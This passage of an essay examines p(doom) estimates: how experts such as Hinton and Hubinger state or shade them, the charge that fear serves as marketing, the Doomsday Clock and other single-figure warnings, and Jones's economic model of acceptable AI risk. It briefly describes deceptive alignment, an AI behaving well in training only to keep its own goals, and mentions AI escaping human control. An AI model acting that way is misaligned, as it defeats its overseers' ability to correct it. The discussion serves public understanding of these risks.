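Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), Hinton told The Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and said that nobody would get into a car they were told had a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

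On this account, he gives a number for its effect on listeners, which is closer to shading than his answer to METR was. But a wish to alarm people doesn't explain why he chose the lower of his two figures, since even fewer people would get into a car with a 50 percent chance of rolling over. He may think people would dismiss 50 percent as hysterical, or he may trust the lower figure more.

### Counting the same opinion twice

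Giving weight to other people's opinions usually makes one person's estimate more accurate, but it distorts the result when someone else averages those estimates. Suppose five experts have independent impressions of 60, 60, 60, 5 and 5 percent, which average 38 percent. If each had read a prominent estimate of 10 percent and moved halfway toward it before answering, they would say 35, 35, 35, 7.5 and 7.5 percent, and the average would fall to 24 percent.

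Nobody in this example lied or learned anything new about AI. The published 10 percent was one opinion, but it counts for half of every answer. If it had been weighted equally with the five experts' own opinions, the average would have been about 33 percent. Readers also can't tell from the answers that three of the five experts think catastrophe more likely than not, and the experts seem to agree more than they do.

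A listener who knew that everyone had moved halfway toward 10 could double 24 and subtract 10 to recover the original average of 38. But people almost never say how far they moved, or toward whose estimate. If the prominent estimate had been 90 percent, the same adjustment would have raised the average of the five answers to 64.

Hinton's figures show how much this can matter. LeCun shared the Turing Award with him, so Hinton's "everybody I know" presumably includes LeCun. Averaging 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's public range, with LeCun's 0.01 percent gives about 7.5 percent but counts LeCun's view twice. Using Hinton's independent impression instead would give at least 25 percent.

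A published figure can also make people's views seem closer to it than they are. In a 2022 discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader referred to 10 percent as the "commonly used" chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century. Paul Christiano, who considered himself relatively optimistic by the forum's standards, replied that his own total estimate was more like 40 percent and that he doubted 10 percent was typical there.

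The critic who argued with Zvi Mowshowitz at LessOnline thinks people should contribute their independent impressions to any average. He would contribute 100 percent, because he cannot tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough. He knows that 100 percent isn't a reasonable belief, and his estimate drops a lot when he allows for his own ignorance.

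That goes too far, because an independent impression should leave out other people's conclusions but not the speaker's own knowledge that they make mistakes. If everyone reported what they could imagine, the average would mostly measure how good people are at making up stories.

A commenter objected that an outside view isn't just a summary of other people's opinions. Theirs also draws on history, such as what happened when humans met Neanderthals, or how early governments trained standing armies without suffering a coup. Some of this may be double counting, but some of it is evidence that others haven't used.

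Adjustments of this kind can be as large as Hinton's. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes an earlier calculation that combined probabilities for 11 claims into an "inside view" of about 37.5 percent. The writer felt that this was far too high, corrected it for biases and missing factors, and arrived at 3.38 percent. The corrections lowered the odds of doom by a factor of about 17. A reader who hears only "3.38 percent" can't tell that the figure depends mostly on the corrections, or that the writer looked for them because the first answer seemed wrong.

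### Hubinger's 80 percent and his 10 percent

Wright listed two figures from Hubinger in the same article, "more than 10 percent" and an earlier one of about 80 percent. Readers could easily conclude that Hubinger had become far less worried, or that he had toned down his number for a mass audience.

The 80 percent comes from the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), a talk transcript that Hubinger posted under his username on 30 August 2022. In deceptive alignment, an AI system behaves well during training only so that its own goals survive it. Asked how likely this was, Hubinger gave some numbers "off the top of my head", among them a 60 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment alone, and asked people not to take them too seriously. When a reader asked whether the 60 percent was unconditional, Hubinger said yes, and that he usually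 gave about 80 percent for existential risk from AI of every kind.

Christiano then said that extinction made up about half of his own total. Hubinger replied that about 80 percent of the existential risk he estimated did not involve extinction. That leaves a fifth of his 80 percent total, or about 16 percent, for extinction. Hubinger put the figure at about 20 percent and noted that it was close to Christiano's.

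The figure to compare with his 2026 post on X is 16 to 20 percent, not 80, because most of the 80 percent was for futures in which people survive but humanity's potential is ruined, and the post didn't cover those. The post also covered only the next ten years, whereas the 2022 figure had no deadline, so someone could consistently give a 16 percent chance that AI ever kills everyone and an 11 percent chance that it does so by September 2036.

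The two statements don't show whether he changed his mind. If he thought in 2022 that half the extinction risk fell within the next ten years, his ten-year estimate was about 8 percent, and he has since become more worried. If he thought nearly all of it did, his estimate was about 16 percent, which is also "more than 10", so it may not have changed.

They also don't rule out deliberate understatement. A speaker who believes 60 percent can truthfully say "more than 10 percent" and leave most listeners thinking the number is much lower. The post doesn't show whether Hubinger was doing this.

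### The charge that insiders play down the risk

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He didn't name them or give any figures. Axios partly supported him, reporting that its journalists had spoken for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". But it didn't compare anyone's private statements with their public ones. Days earlier, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said publicly that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

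People can also express more fear without believing the risk is higher. An executive might calmly tell a reporter that the risk is 10 percent, then admit to a colleague over dinner that it keeps them awake. In that case, Coxon would have heard more fear in private, though the number was the same.

The complaint predates Coxon's post. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI safety company Conjecture, published an essay in 2023 called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". In 2025 Nate Soares of MIRI argued for courage in speaking about AI danger, which suggests he thought people were not saying everything they believed. All three know the field well, but they also want stronger public warnings, so they may mistake sincere moderates for people who are holding back.

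A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had earlier accused effective altruists of having a record of "low-balling" the risk in public, and gave some evidence. The commenter had corresponded privately with researchers in 2017 and concluded that over 80 percent of specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The commenter thought that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had not conveyed this when it summarized the field.

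Another participant asked about probabilities that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had given in 2014. The commenter accepted that most of the institute's staff had probably put extinction below 10 percent then, as most of 80,000 Hours' staff probably had in 2017. That weakens the charge considerably. If 80,000 Hours gave readers its own view, which was lower than that of the experts it had talked to, it wasn't understating what it believed. It would have misled readers only if it presented the lower figure as the experts' view.

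Published estimates can be too low on average even if everyone states the number they believe. People discussing *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey run by a MIRI employee, wondered why the answers were higher than figures that researchers had published elsewhere. One suggestion was that researchers with lower estimates are more likely to make them public. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 5 percent and five put it at 50. If four of the pessimists don't publish because they don't want their names attached to such a high number, the published average is 12.5 percent instead of 27.5.

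Two other explanations came up in the same discussion, chance and the influence of the person asking. Respondents who knew the survey came from someone very worried about AI might have raised their answers to please him. Even answers to a private survey may therefore differ from what people believe.

Asking permission to share answers can have a similar effect. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, the organizers asked leaders in AI safety for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 25 percent among the 59 people who let the organizers share their answers. Outsiders can't tell whether those who refused were more worried, less worried or just private. If organizers told a random half of the respondents that their answers would be published with their names, the difference between the halves would show how much people change their answers for the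 public on average, but not whether any particular executive does.

Hinton's career suggests that a job can affect how much people say. In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, CBS asked him to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He left Google that spring, and before the end of the year he was giving a figure of about 10 percent.

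Hinton told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75, but had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to The New York Times. He was therefore plausibly holding back in March. He may also not have had a number yet, since he has kept saying that nobody knows how to estimate one. He had no employer by 2024, so concern for one can't explain why he was still giving 10 to 20 percent that year.

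### The charge that fear sells

In June 2026, almost three months before Hubinger's post, Newport accused Silicon Valley in The New York Times of a "self-serving and morally untenable addiction to doom trolling". By "doom trolling" he meant frightening people about AI to serve the industry's own interests. Critics have suggested that fear might make the products seem more powerful and raise the companies' valuations, or that it might lead to regulations that large companies can afford and new competitors can't.

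The timing of the September posts encouraged this suspicion, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either calculated fear marketing or a terrible communications mistake. These explanations nearly contradict each other, because a post that was a mistake probably wasn't planned to help the share sale.

Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained [absurdly clever] marketing". His denial is weak evidence, because a dishonest researcher would have denied it too. Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is better evidence of sincerity, since it could have cost him a lot of money, but he gave no probability.

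Hubinger's 2022 comment is even better evidence that he states the number he believes. He put existential risk at about 80 percent and extinction at 16 to 20 percent in a reply to a 72-minute transcript about deceptive alignment, on a small specialist forum where customers and investors weren't reading. He is unlikely to have invented his concern to help Anthropic sell shares in 2026, since he had expressed it four years earlier, with a more alarming figure, to people who were likely to argue with it.

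People with no AI products to sell have given similar estimates. Hinton had left Google by the time he named a figure, and Yoshua Bengio is an academic. Their estimates make it unlikely that the companies' marketing departments invented the high numbers, but they don't show that every executive who repeats one believes it.

Anthropic also kept warning about AI after taking new investment. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, joked that the company's new investors would have only themselves to blame if things went wrong, because Dario Amodei had warned them. Amodei had brought up AI-assisted bioweapons again the day before. Kennedy also reports that Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning about its own technology.

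Critics could answer that a company has as much reason to seem powerful after the sale as before it, because it then has a share price to support. A company that sells shares also has a legal reason to mention dangers, since investors may sue if it hides them. Amodei's warnings would look the same from outside whether he were sincere, promoting the company or following his lawyers' advice, and all three could easily be true.

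Wright thinks there is "almost certainly some truth" in the marketing theory. Companies gain nothing if they scare people into a boycott, but they may gain from presenting AI as an otherworldly and unstoppable force. Wright cites an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist called AI "an alien mind".

In this version of the theory, speakers can state the number they believe. A company can benefit from its employees' real fear by letting them speak and then telling investors how powerful its systems are. Thomas denies that the researchers are pretending, but their fear could still be useful to their employer. That usefulness wouldn't show whether the estimate is too high.

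To prove that a public estimate is higher or lower than the speaker believes, an outsider would need the speaker's private estimate on the same question from about the same time. Such pairs are rare. Hinton stated both of his numbers himself and gave an honest reason for the gap, while Hubinger's two numbers were for different questions. For most executives, outsiders have only the public number and someone else's account of the executive's mood.

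### What else a prediction is for

Harford points out that people make predictions for many reasons, most commonly as small talk. A guess about who will win the Champions League starts a conversation and feels more intelligent than a remark about the weather. Some p(doom) figures seem to be small talk too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards. It argues that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the whole field, and that people lose sight of this once they get used to swapping figures at parties. People who give a number as small talk may not be deliberately raising or lowering it, because they may never have asked themselves whether they believe it.

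Predictions also attract attention and build reputations. Harford's example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Isaac Newton's ideas to the economy. His method didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily. Someone who predicts extinction can't do that, because no one would be alive afterward. They can only get credit beforehand, for seeming brave or farsighted, whether or not their number is right.

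The strangest purpose of forecasting on Harford's list is the forecaster's own survival. King Louis XI's court astrologer correctly predicted that a lady would die within a week. The king, suspecting that he had either murdered her or really foreseen her death, decided to execute him, but first asked him when he would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and the king let him live. The prediction worked because it gave the king a reason to protect him. An AI company does something similar when it tells the public that superintelligence may kill everyone and that only a careful company like itself can prevent this.

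Finally, some people make predictions to help themselves or others make better decisions. Of the purposes listed, only this one depends much on whether the number is the speaker's real estimate. But a forecast can serve several purposes at once. Hubinger may have wanted both to draw attention to the problem and to improve decisions about it, and an honest estimate of 10 percent would have served both purposes.

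Sam Altman hasn't given a number, so nobody can accuse him of giving one he doesn't believe. He believes the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is above zero, but Wright quotes him as saying he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". Altman may well be sincere, since Hinton, who does give a figure, also says that nobody knows how to estimate it sensibly.

But people who ask for a p(doom) rarely expect an exact number. Hubinger gave only a minimum, and Hinton gives a range whose top is twice its bottom. Altman could say whether his estimate is above or below 1 percent without giving an exact number. That would be more informative than "above zero", and people could hold him to it later.

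## The Doomsday Clock and other single-figure warnings

People were reducing the danger of global catastrophe to one figure long before p(doom). The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stands for the end of civilization. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit, has moved the hands 27 times since 1947. In January 2026 it set them at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been.

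Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin in 1945. Two years later it grew from a newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. According to *The Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2017), the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the physicists, first considered the symbol for uranium. She drew a clock instead after hearing how urgently the scientists talked about controlling the bomb. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye".

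The drawing became an indicator in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. Rabinowitch consulted scientists in many countries but made the decision himself until he died in 1973. A panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, has made it since then. Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, told Shapira (2026) that there is "no math involved." He said specialists in each danger write papers and present them to the others, and the board discusses whether the past year made things better or worse until it reaches a consensus.

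The main settings, with reasons drawn largely from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, are these:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf liked the look of it |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | first Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | the superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
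| 1963 | 12 minutes | treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | end of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change counts for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | nuclear tensions, climate change and disinformation |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | the same dangers, with arms control in decline |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | war in Ukraine |
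| 2025 | 89 seconds | leaders fail to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | rivalry between major powers and the collapse of cooperation |

AI was a secondary factor in the 2026 decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) mainly blames a "failure of leadership" in countries such as Russia, China and the United States. It mentions that AI might help someone design a deadly pathogen, and that it is a source of disinformation and a component of military systems. The Bulletin's companion piece, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), adds that AI may soon advise commanders on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither document mentions an AI system that escapes human control, which is what many people have in mind when they give a p(doom).

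Shapira complained about this omission, and Holz, who chairs the board, answered that it does discuss loss of control. Earlier in the interview, Holz had put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2050 at 10 to 20 percent. For the end of civilization from any cause within about a century, he gave a spread of probabilities that peaked at 30 or 40 percent, perhaps 50. These are his own figures, not the board's, and they can't be inferred from "85 seconds", so the p(doom) question revealed more about his view of AI than the clock did. Two years earlier, Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, had said the organization was "not yet convinced" that AI was an existential threat.

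### Why 85 seconds is not a probability

An event with a 10 percent probability is twice as likely as one with a 5 percent probability, whoever gives the figures, but minutes to midnight on the Doomsday Clock have no such fixed meaning. The hand was twelve times as far from midnight in 1991 as in 2026, yet the Bulletin doesn't claim that civilization has become twelve times as likely to end. If it did, a 40 percent probability in 2026 would imply about 3 percent in 1991.

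The settings also depend on where Langsdorf first drew the minute hand. If she had chosen 11:30 because it looked better, the same later moves would have left the clock at more than 24 minutes to midnight, and few newspapers would have given that front-page coverage.

Her choice left little room to move the hand closer to midnight. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* made this point when the clock stood at three minutes to midnight, and also objected to its "faux precision". The Bulletin has since moved the hand in smaller and smaller steps. It moved the hand by a minute in 1953 in response to the hydrogen bomb, but by only one second in 2025, when the board explained that even this was a sign of extreme danger. Roman Yampolskiy similarly takes smaller and smaller steps towards 100% when he adds another nine to his p(doom).

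At most, the clock ranks years from safer to more dangerous, and even that ranking is doubtful because the board starts from the previous setting and asks what has changed. If it judged things slightly worse every year, the hand would eventually pass the 1953 mark even if no one had carefully compared the present with 1953. The Bulletin did make that comparison in 2020, however, when it called the world more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War.

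No event could prove a setting wrong. If a nuclear war had broken out in 1992, the setting of 17 minutes to midnight would have looked foolish, but the Bulletin could have replied that it never predicted anything. Benedict, who ran the organization until 2015, writes that the clock "is not a forecasting tool" and compares the board to a doctor making a diagnosis. But researchers can check doctors' diagnoses against what happens to thousands of patients. The absence of a disaster doesn't refute the clock either, since its purpose is to make people prevent one. The Conversation's *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* cites the clock as an example of a prophecy that may defeat itself.

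Readers may understandably take the clock as an estimate of probability, because the Bulletin has sometimes used the language of forecasting. In 2015 and 2016 the board warned that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", and in 2026 it wrote that delay had increased the probability.

Another problem is that the board combines several dangers in one setting. In 1953, two minutes to midnight described the threat of nuclear war, but in 2018 the same setting also covered climate change and other threats. In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Rühle (2017) doubted that climate change or cyberattacks belonged in the same category as nuclear war and found the message "increasingly muddled".

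Holz has a good reason for combining them. If an AI system in a nuclear command center makes a mistake and starts a war, both AI and nuclear weapons caused it. Suppose nuclear war has a 10 percent chance without such systems and a 15 percent chance with them. Someone who lists the dangers separately has to decide whether to count the extra 5 points under AI or nuclear weapons, which is unnecessary with a single total. Holz has been trying to write an equation for doomsday, and says that even mild links between the dangers change the result radically.

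But a percentage could cover all the dangers just as well as a clock. Shapira suggested that the Bulletin publish a table converting its settings into probabilities, and Holz said he would love to. The clock's makers never designed it for that conversion, and Lawfare's *Building a Better Doomsday Clock* says that "seconds don't translate well to probabilities".

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for days. According to *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (Chivers, 2020), President Kennedy later said the odds of war had been between one in three and even at the worst point. He didn't know that the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 had wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The submarine was under attack from warning charges, and the captain couldn't find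 out whether war had begun. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface instead.

The clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight even when the Bulletin printed a guest editorial by Harrison Brown that Wargowski (2022), in *Deja vu and nuclear roulette*, calls a "wake-up call". The Bulletin next changed the clock in October 1963, moving it back to 12 minutes because of the test ban treaty. The clock had never been so far from midnight, but in the announcement, quoted by ClearanceJobs, the Bulletin still called the hope of escaping nuclear destruction "slim".

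Benedict explains that the clock did not move during the crisis because people knew too little about the circumstances or how it would end. This is a weak excuse, because uncertainty about the outcome is the reason to have a measure of danger. The more serious problem was practical, since the clock could not have kept up with a crisis that began and ended within days. Even Chivers, who dislikes the clock, accepts this.

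Rabinowitch gave a better explanation. He wanted the clock to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not every rise and fall in the contest between the superpowers. But a close call is also evidence about the continuous danger. If two leaders who didn't want a war could come that near to one, the danger before the crisis had probably been greater than people thought. The move to 12 minutes reflected only the later improvement from the treaty and the new hotline between Washington and Moscow. That improvement may or may not have brought the danger below the level people had assumed before the crisis.

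Someone estimating the probability of nuclear war for that year would have found it harder to leave the estimate unchanged. If they agreed with Kennedy, they would have had to raise it to at least a third in late October and lower it a few weeks later.

Critics often use the crisis to question the clock's recent settings. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* argues that nuclear danger was plainly greater in the 1960s and 1970s, when the clock stood between seven and twelve minutes to midnight. Holz disagrees. He says this is the most dangerous moment in the clock's history, partly because arms control is disappearing, three large powers are now competing instead of two, and the public has stopped paying attention.

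His own probabilities make that hard to accept without further explanation. Holz thinks humanity had at best an even chance of getting through the Cold War. Spread evenly over 44 years, that is a risk of about 1.6 percent a year. A 40 percent chance of doom over the next century is about 0.5 percent a year, a third as much. He could reply that most of the risk lies in the next few years, or that he meant the figures very roughly. But a listener can raise the objection only because he stated probabilities, since nobody could find such a contradiction between clock settings of 7 minutes and 85 seconds.

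### The Bulletin's critics and the clock's influence

In 2022, a team of Stanford students preparing for an ethics competition spent hours in the Bulletin's archives trying to find out how the board sets the clock. Their coach, who worked for a board member, described the result in the Bulletin, in *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022). The students believed the board had thought carefully, but they could not tell how many seconds any event was worth. Their captain said the board seemed to have "figured out what the general vibe was" and put a number on it. Bronson had answered a similar complaint from Steven Pinker by telling him to learn about the "painstaking and serious process" behind the setting, which the students had tried and failed to do.

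The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* quotes Bronson as saying that the clock is a judgment by experts, "not a model spitting out a number." The Dispatch accepts this but objects that the judgments are political, and that people treat them as science because atomic scientists make them.

Benedict answers that human survival is not a partisan cause. She wrote in 2017 that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as toward it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. The record supports only part of this. By then, the hand had moved toward midnight 14 times and away from it eight times, and it has since moved closer five more times. But six of the eight moves away came under Republicans, which counts against the view that the Bulletin simply rewards Democrats.

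Chivers instead criticizes the clock as public relations presented as risk assessment, and thinks it frightens people who already find it easy to believe they live in the worst of times. Vaidyanathan also worries about fear, and mentions a nuclear policy expert who has had to write to people who were suicidal because they believed nuclear war was imminent. Neither shows that the clock caused such despair, which could as easily come from the news.

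The clock attracts coverage. The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* called the announcement a "fun annual news event". In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione calls the clock probably the world's most cited measure of nuclear risk. Alexandra Bell, who now runs the Bulletin, doubts that a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people, and says traffic to its website is rising.

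There is much less evidence that the clock changes anyone's mind. Vaidyanathan asked the Bulletin to study its effect on the public systematically. Bell and Cirincione cite the attention the clock gets, but neither names a treaty or a vote that it influenced. The Bulletin moved the hand in 1963 and 1991 after governments had signed treaties, so those moves don't show whether the clock influenced policy. Benedict believes that humanity has survived partly because leaders heeded warnings, but many others were also warning them, and the missile crisis must have frightened Kennedy more than the clock did.

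The clock may not hold people's attention either. The 404 Media writer, who had covered the announcement for a decade, admitted to feeling "numb and cynical". When the reporter asked how close the hand could get before the metaphor stopped working, Bell said, "I hope we never have to find out." Cirincione, who wants to keep the clock, fears that it loses its power this close to midnight.

### Other warnings in a single figure

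The US government had a similar problem with its color-coded terrorism alert. It introduced the scale in March 2002, with five levels from green (low) to red (severe), and never lowered the national level below yellow, the middle one. People heard that the threat was "elevated" or "high" without learning where an attack might happen or what to do differently. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that other cabinet members had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 election, which added to suspicions that politics influenced the level. An official review in 2009 found that the public had lost confidence in the system, and the government dropped it in 2011. Officials now issue alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions where possible and expire on a stated date.

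Martin Rees's estimate, which Tim Tyler cited in the first known comment about p(doom), is much closer to a p(doom). In *Our Final Century*, published in 2003, Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. His estimate has an outcome, a deadline and a named author, though it covers every cause and doesn't require human extinction. The title sounds more certain than the estimate. Rees has often told audiences that he wanted a question mark after it, that the British publisher removed the question mark, and that the American publisher renamed the book *Our Final Hour*. Rees also bet that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in one event by the end of 2020, and Pinker took the other side. After COVID-19, the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, which people still dispute.

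The closest imitation of the Doomsday Clock is the AI Safety Clock, which concerns only AI. IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched it in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. A year later, IMD moved it four minutes, the largest move up to then, to 20 minutes (IMD, 2025), and by early September 2026 it stood at 18. Midnight on this clock is the point at which AI outside human control could cause significant harm, so its 18 minutes can't be compared with the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page describes software that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds for signs of how capable and independent AI is, how far it can act in the physical world, and how well governments regulate it.

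IMD contrasts this with the probabilities that people such as Geoffrey Hinton give, which it calls "speculative opinions based solely on subjective assessments". Yet it also analyzes a collection of those opinions and adds its own experts' judgments. Michael Wade, who created the clock, wrote in TIME that it was "based on hard data" and that at 29 minutes to midnight we were "about halfway there". He must have been measuring from an hour before midnight. By that measure, the Doomsday Clock was already 88 percent of the way to midnight when Langsdorf first drew it. The websites and news feeds are real data, but the software that turns them into minutes is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat that step.

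### What carries over to p(doom)

| Figure | Who sets it | What it measures | Can anyone check it? | How it changes | What it asks people to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | a board of experts, by consensus | how close humanity is to destroying civilization | no | after a yearly review, with published reasons | press leaders for arms control, climate action and rules for biology and AI |
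| US terrorism alert | federal officials | the threat of a terrorist attack | hardly, since much of the evidence was secret | when officials saw a new threat | stay alert |
| Rees's even odds | Rees | the chance that civilization survives to 2100 | once, in 2100 | when Rees chooses to revise it | take the dangers of new technology seriously |
| AI Safety Clock | a team at IMD | how close uncontrolled AI is to causing significant harm | no | every few months | regulate AI and manage its risks |
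| P(doom) | anyone who answers the question | the probability of an AI catastrophe, often undefined | for consistency with the person's other probabilities, but rarely against events | when the person changes their mind, often without notice | usually nothing |

People who give a p(doom) could attach an expiry date to each estimate, a lesson from the end of the terrorism alert. Readers would then know when to stop quoting it, and Shane Legg's answer from 2011 could not be listed under 2025. People giving estimates could also publish their reasons whenever the figure changes, as the Bulletin does. Hinton has given 10 to 20 percent for years, sometimes for a takeover and sometimes for extinction. A short note with each answer would show whether he had changed his mind.

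The Bulletin also recommends policies. In its 2026 statement, it asks the United States and Russia to resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all three major powers to discuss guidelines for military AI. Someone who rejects the 85-second setting can still support the talks. A p(doom) on its own includes no proposal to support, which was part of Forlini's complaint about the September posts.

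Other criticisms of the clock don't apply to p(doom). A board that has to agree on one setting hides its disagreements, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did when they settled on "serious possibility". Holz regrets that the board can't publish a spread of probabilities and has to send a simple message. P(doom) figures belong to individuals, so the gap between Yann LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's is public, and a listener can ask either of them to explain.

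Unlike a four-second change on the Doomsday Clock, a change in probability can also be used to calculate whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If the measure would cut someone's p(doom) from 10 percent to 9, they can multiply that one point by the number of lives at stake and compare the result with the cost.

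## When the size of the number changes a decision: Jones's growth model

A p(doom) is an estimate of the total risk, but few decisions depend on the total. A government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure needs to know how much the measure would lower the risk. The size of the risk matters a great deal when a society is deciding whether to build superintelligence at all, because it could avoid the whole risk by refusing. Even then, the society needs the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, rather than an overall p(doom).

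### The largest risk worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk from AI society should accept. In his model, AI raises consumption growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, but starting to use it carries a one-time probability δ of killing everyone. Jones solves for the cutoff δ*, the risk at which building AI and doing without it are equally good.

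To compare the two futures, he adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each year and gives later years less weight. These are the quantities he needs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | yearly consumption per person, with today's level set to 1 | 1 at the start |
| g | yearly growth of consumption | 2% without AI, 10% with it |
| γ | curvature: how quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 |
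| ū | a constant that sets how good it is to be alive | 7 |
| m | share of people who die each year | 1% |
| ρ − b | yearly discount on future well-being, minus the birth rate | 1% |

A person's well-being in a year with consumption c is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and death counts as zero. (At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c.) With γ = 2 it simplifies to ū − 1/c. Raising consumption from 1 to 2 then adds half a unit of well-being, and no increase from 1, however large, could add more than one unit.

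Jones derives ū from the value American policy puts on a life. That value is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, which is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. To match this, well-being today has to be 6, so ū is 7.

The weight on each future year falls by ρ − b + m, or 2 percent a year. With these weights, a constant 7 adds up to 7/0.02 = 350. Jones subtracts the 1/c term, which shrinks as people get richer. That term adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI, which leaves 325, and to 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI, which leaves 341.7.

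A society that builds AI gets 341.7 with probability 1 − δ and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the cutoff δ* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent should build AI, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should not.

The answer changes greatly with the curvature and with what AI does for people's health:

| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption at once | Cutoff with 10% growth and half the death rate |
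|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is close to 1, well-being keeps rising with wealth, so a large enough gain in wealth can justify a high risk of catastrophe. When γ is 2 or 3, more consumption soon adds little to well-being, so even unlimited wealth is worth hardly more than 10 percent growth.

The benefit of longer lives doesn't have this ceiling. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones notes that such gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both are measured in years of life. At γ = 2, halving the death rate would give a cutoff of about 26 percent even without faster growth. Part of that figure comes from a larger population, because the model keeps the birth rate the same while fewer people die.

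The estimate of the risk can matter as much as the curvature. In a simpler version of the model, people face the risk again every year they use the AI. Suppose the risk is 1 percent a year and γ is 1. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but carries a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the loss equals the gain after 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich and have taken a one in three chance of extinction. At 2 percent a year, the loss starts at 12 percent, which already exceeds the gain, so they should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both rates "completely made up", but few people could say with confidence whether the true rate is nearer to 1 percent or 2.

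A LessWrong post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, compares the cutoff to Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who bargained with the devil. Two people with the same p(doom) can favor opposite decisions because one would accept a larger risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries may also accept more risk, since extra income is worth more to them.

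Jones doesn't offer the cutoffs as advice, and there are good reasons not to follow them. The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people disagree, as he acknowledges, and would want a lower cutoff. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which could be better than either building it now or giving it up.

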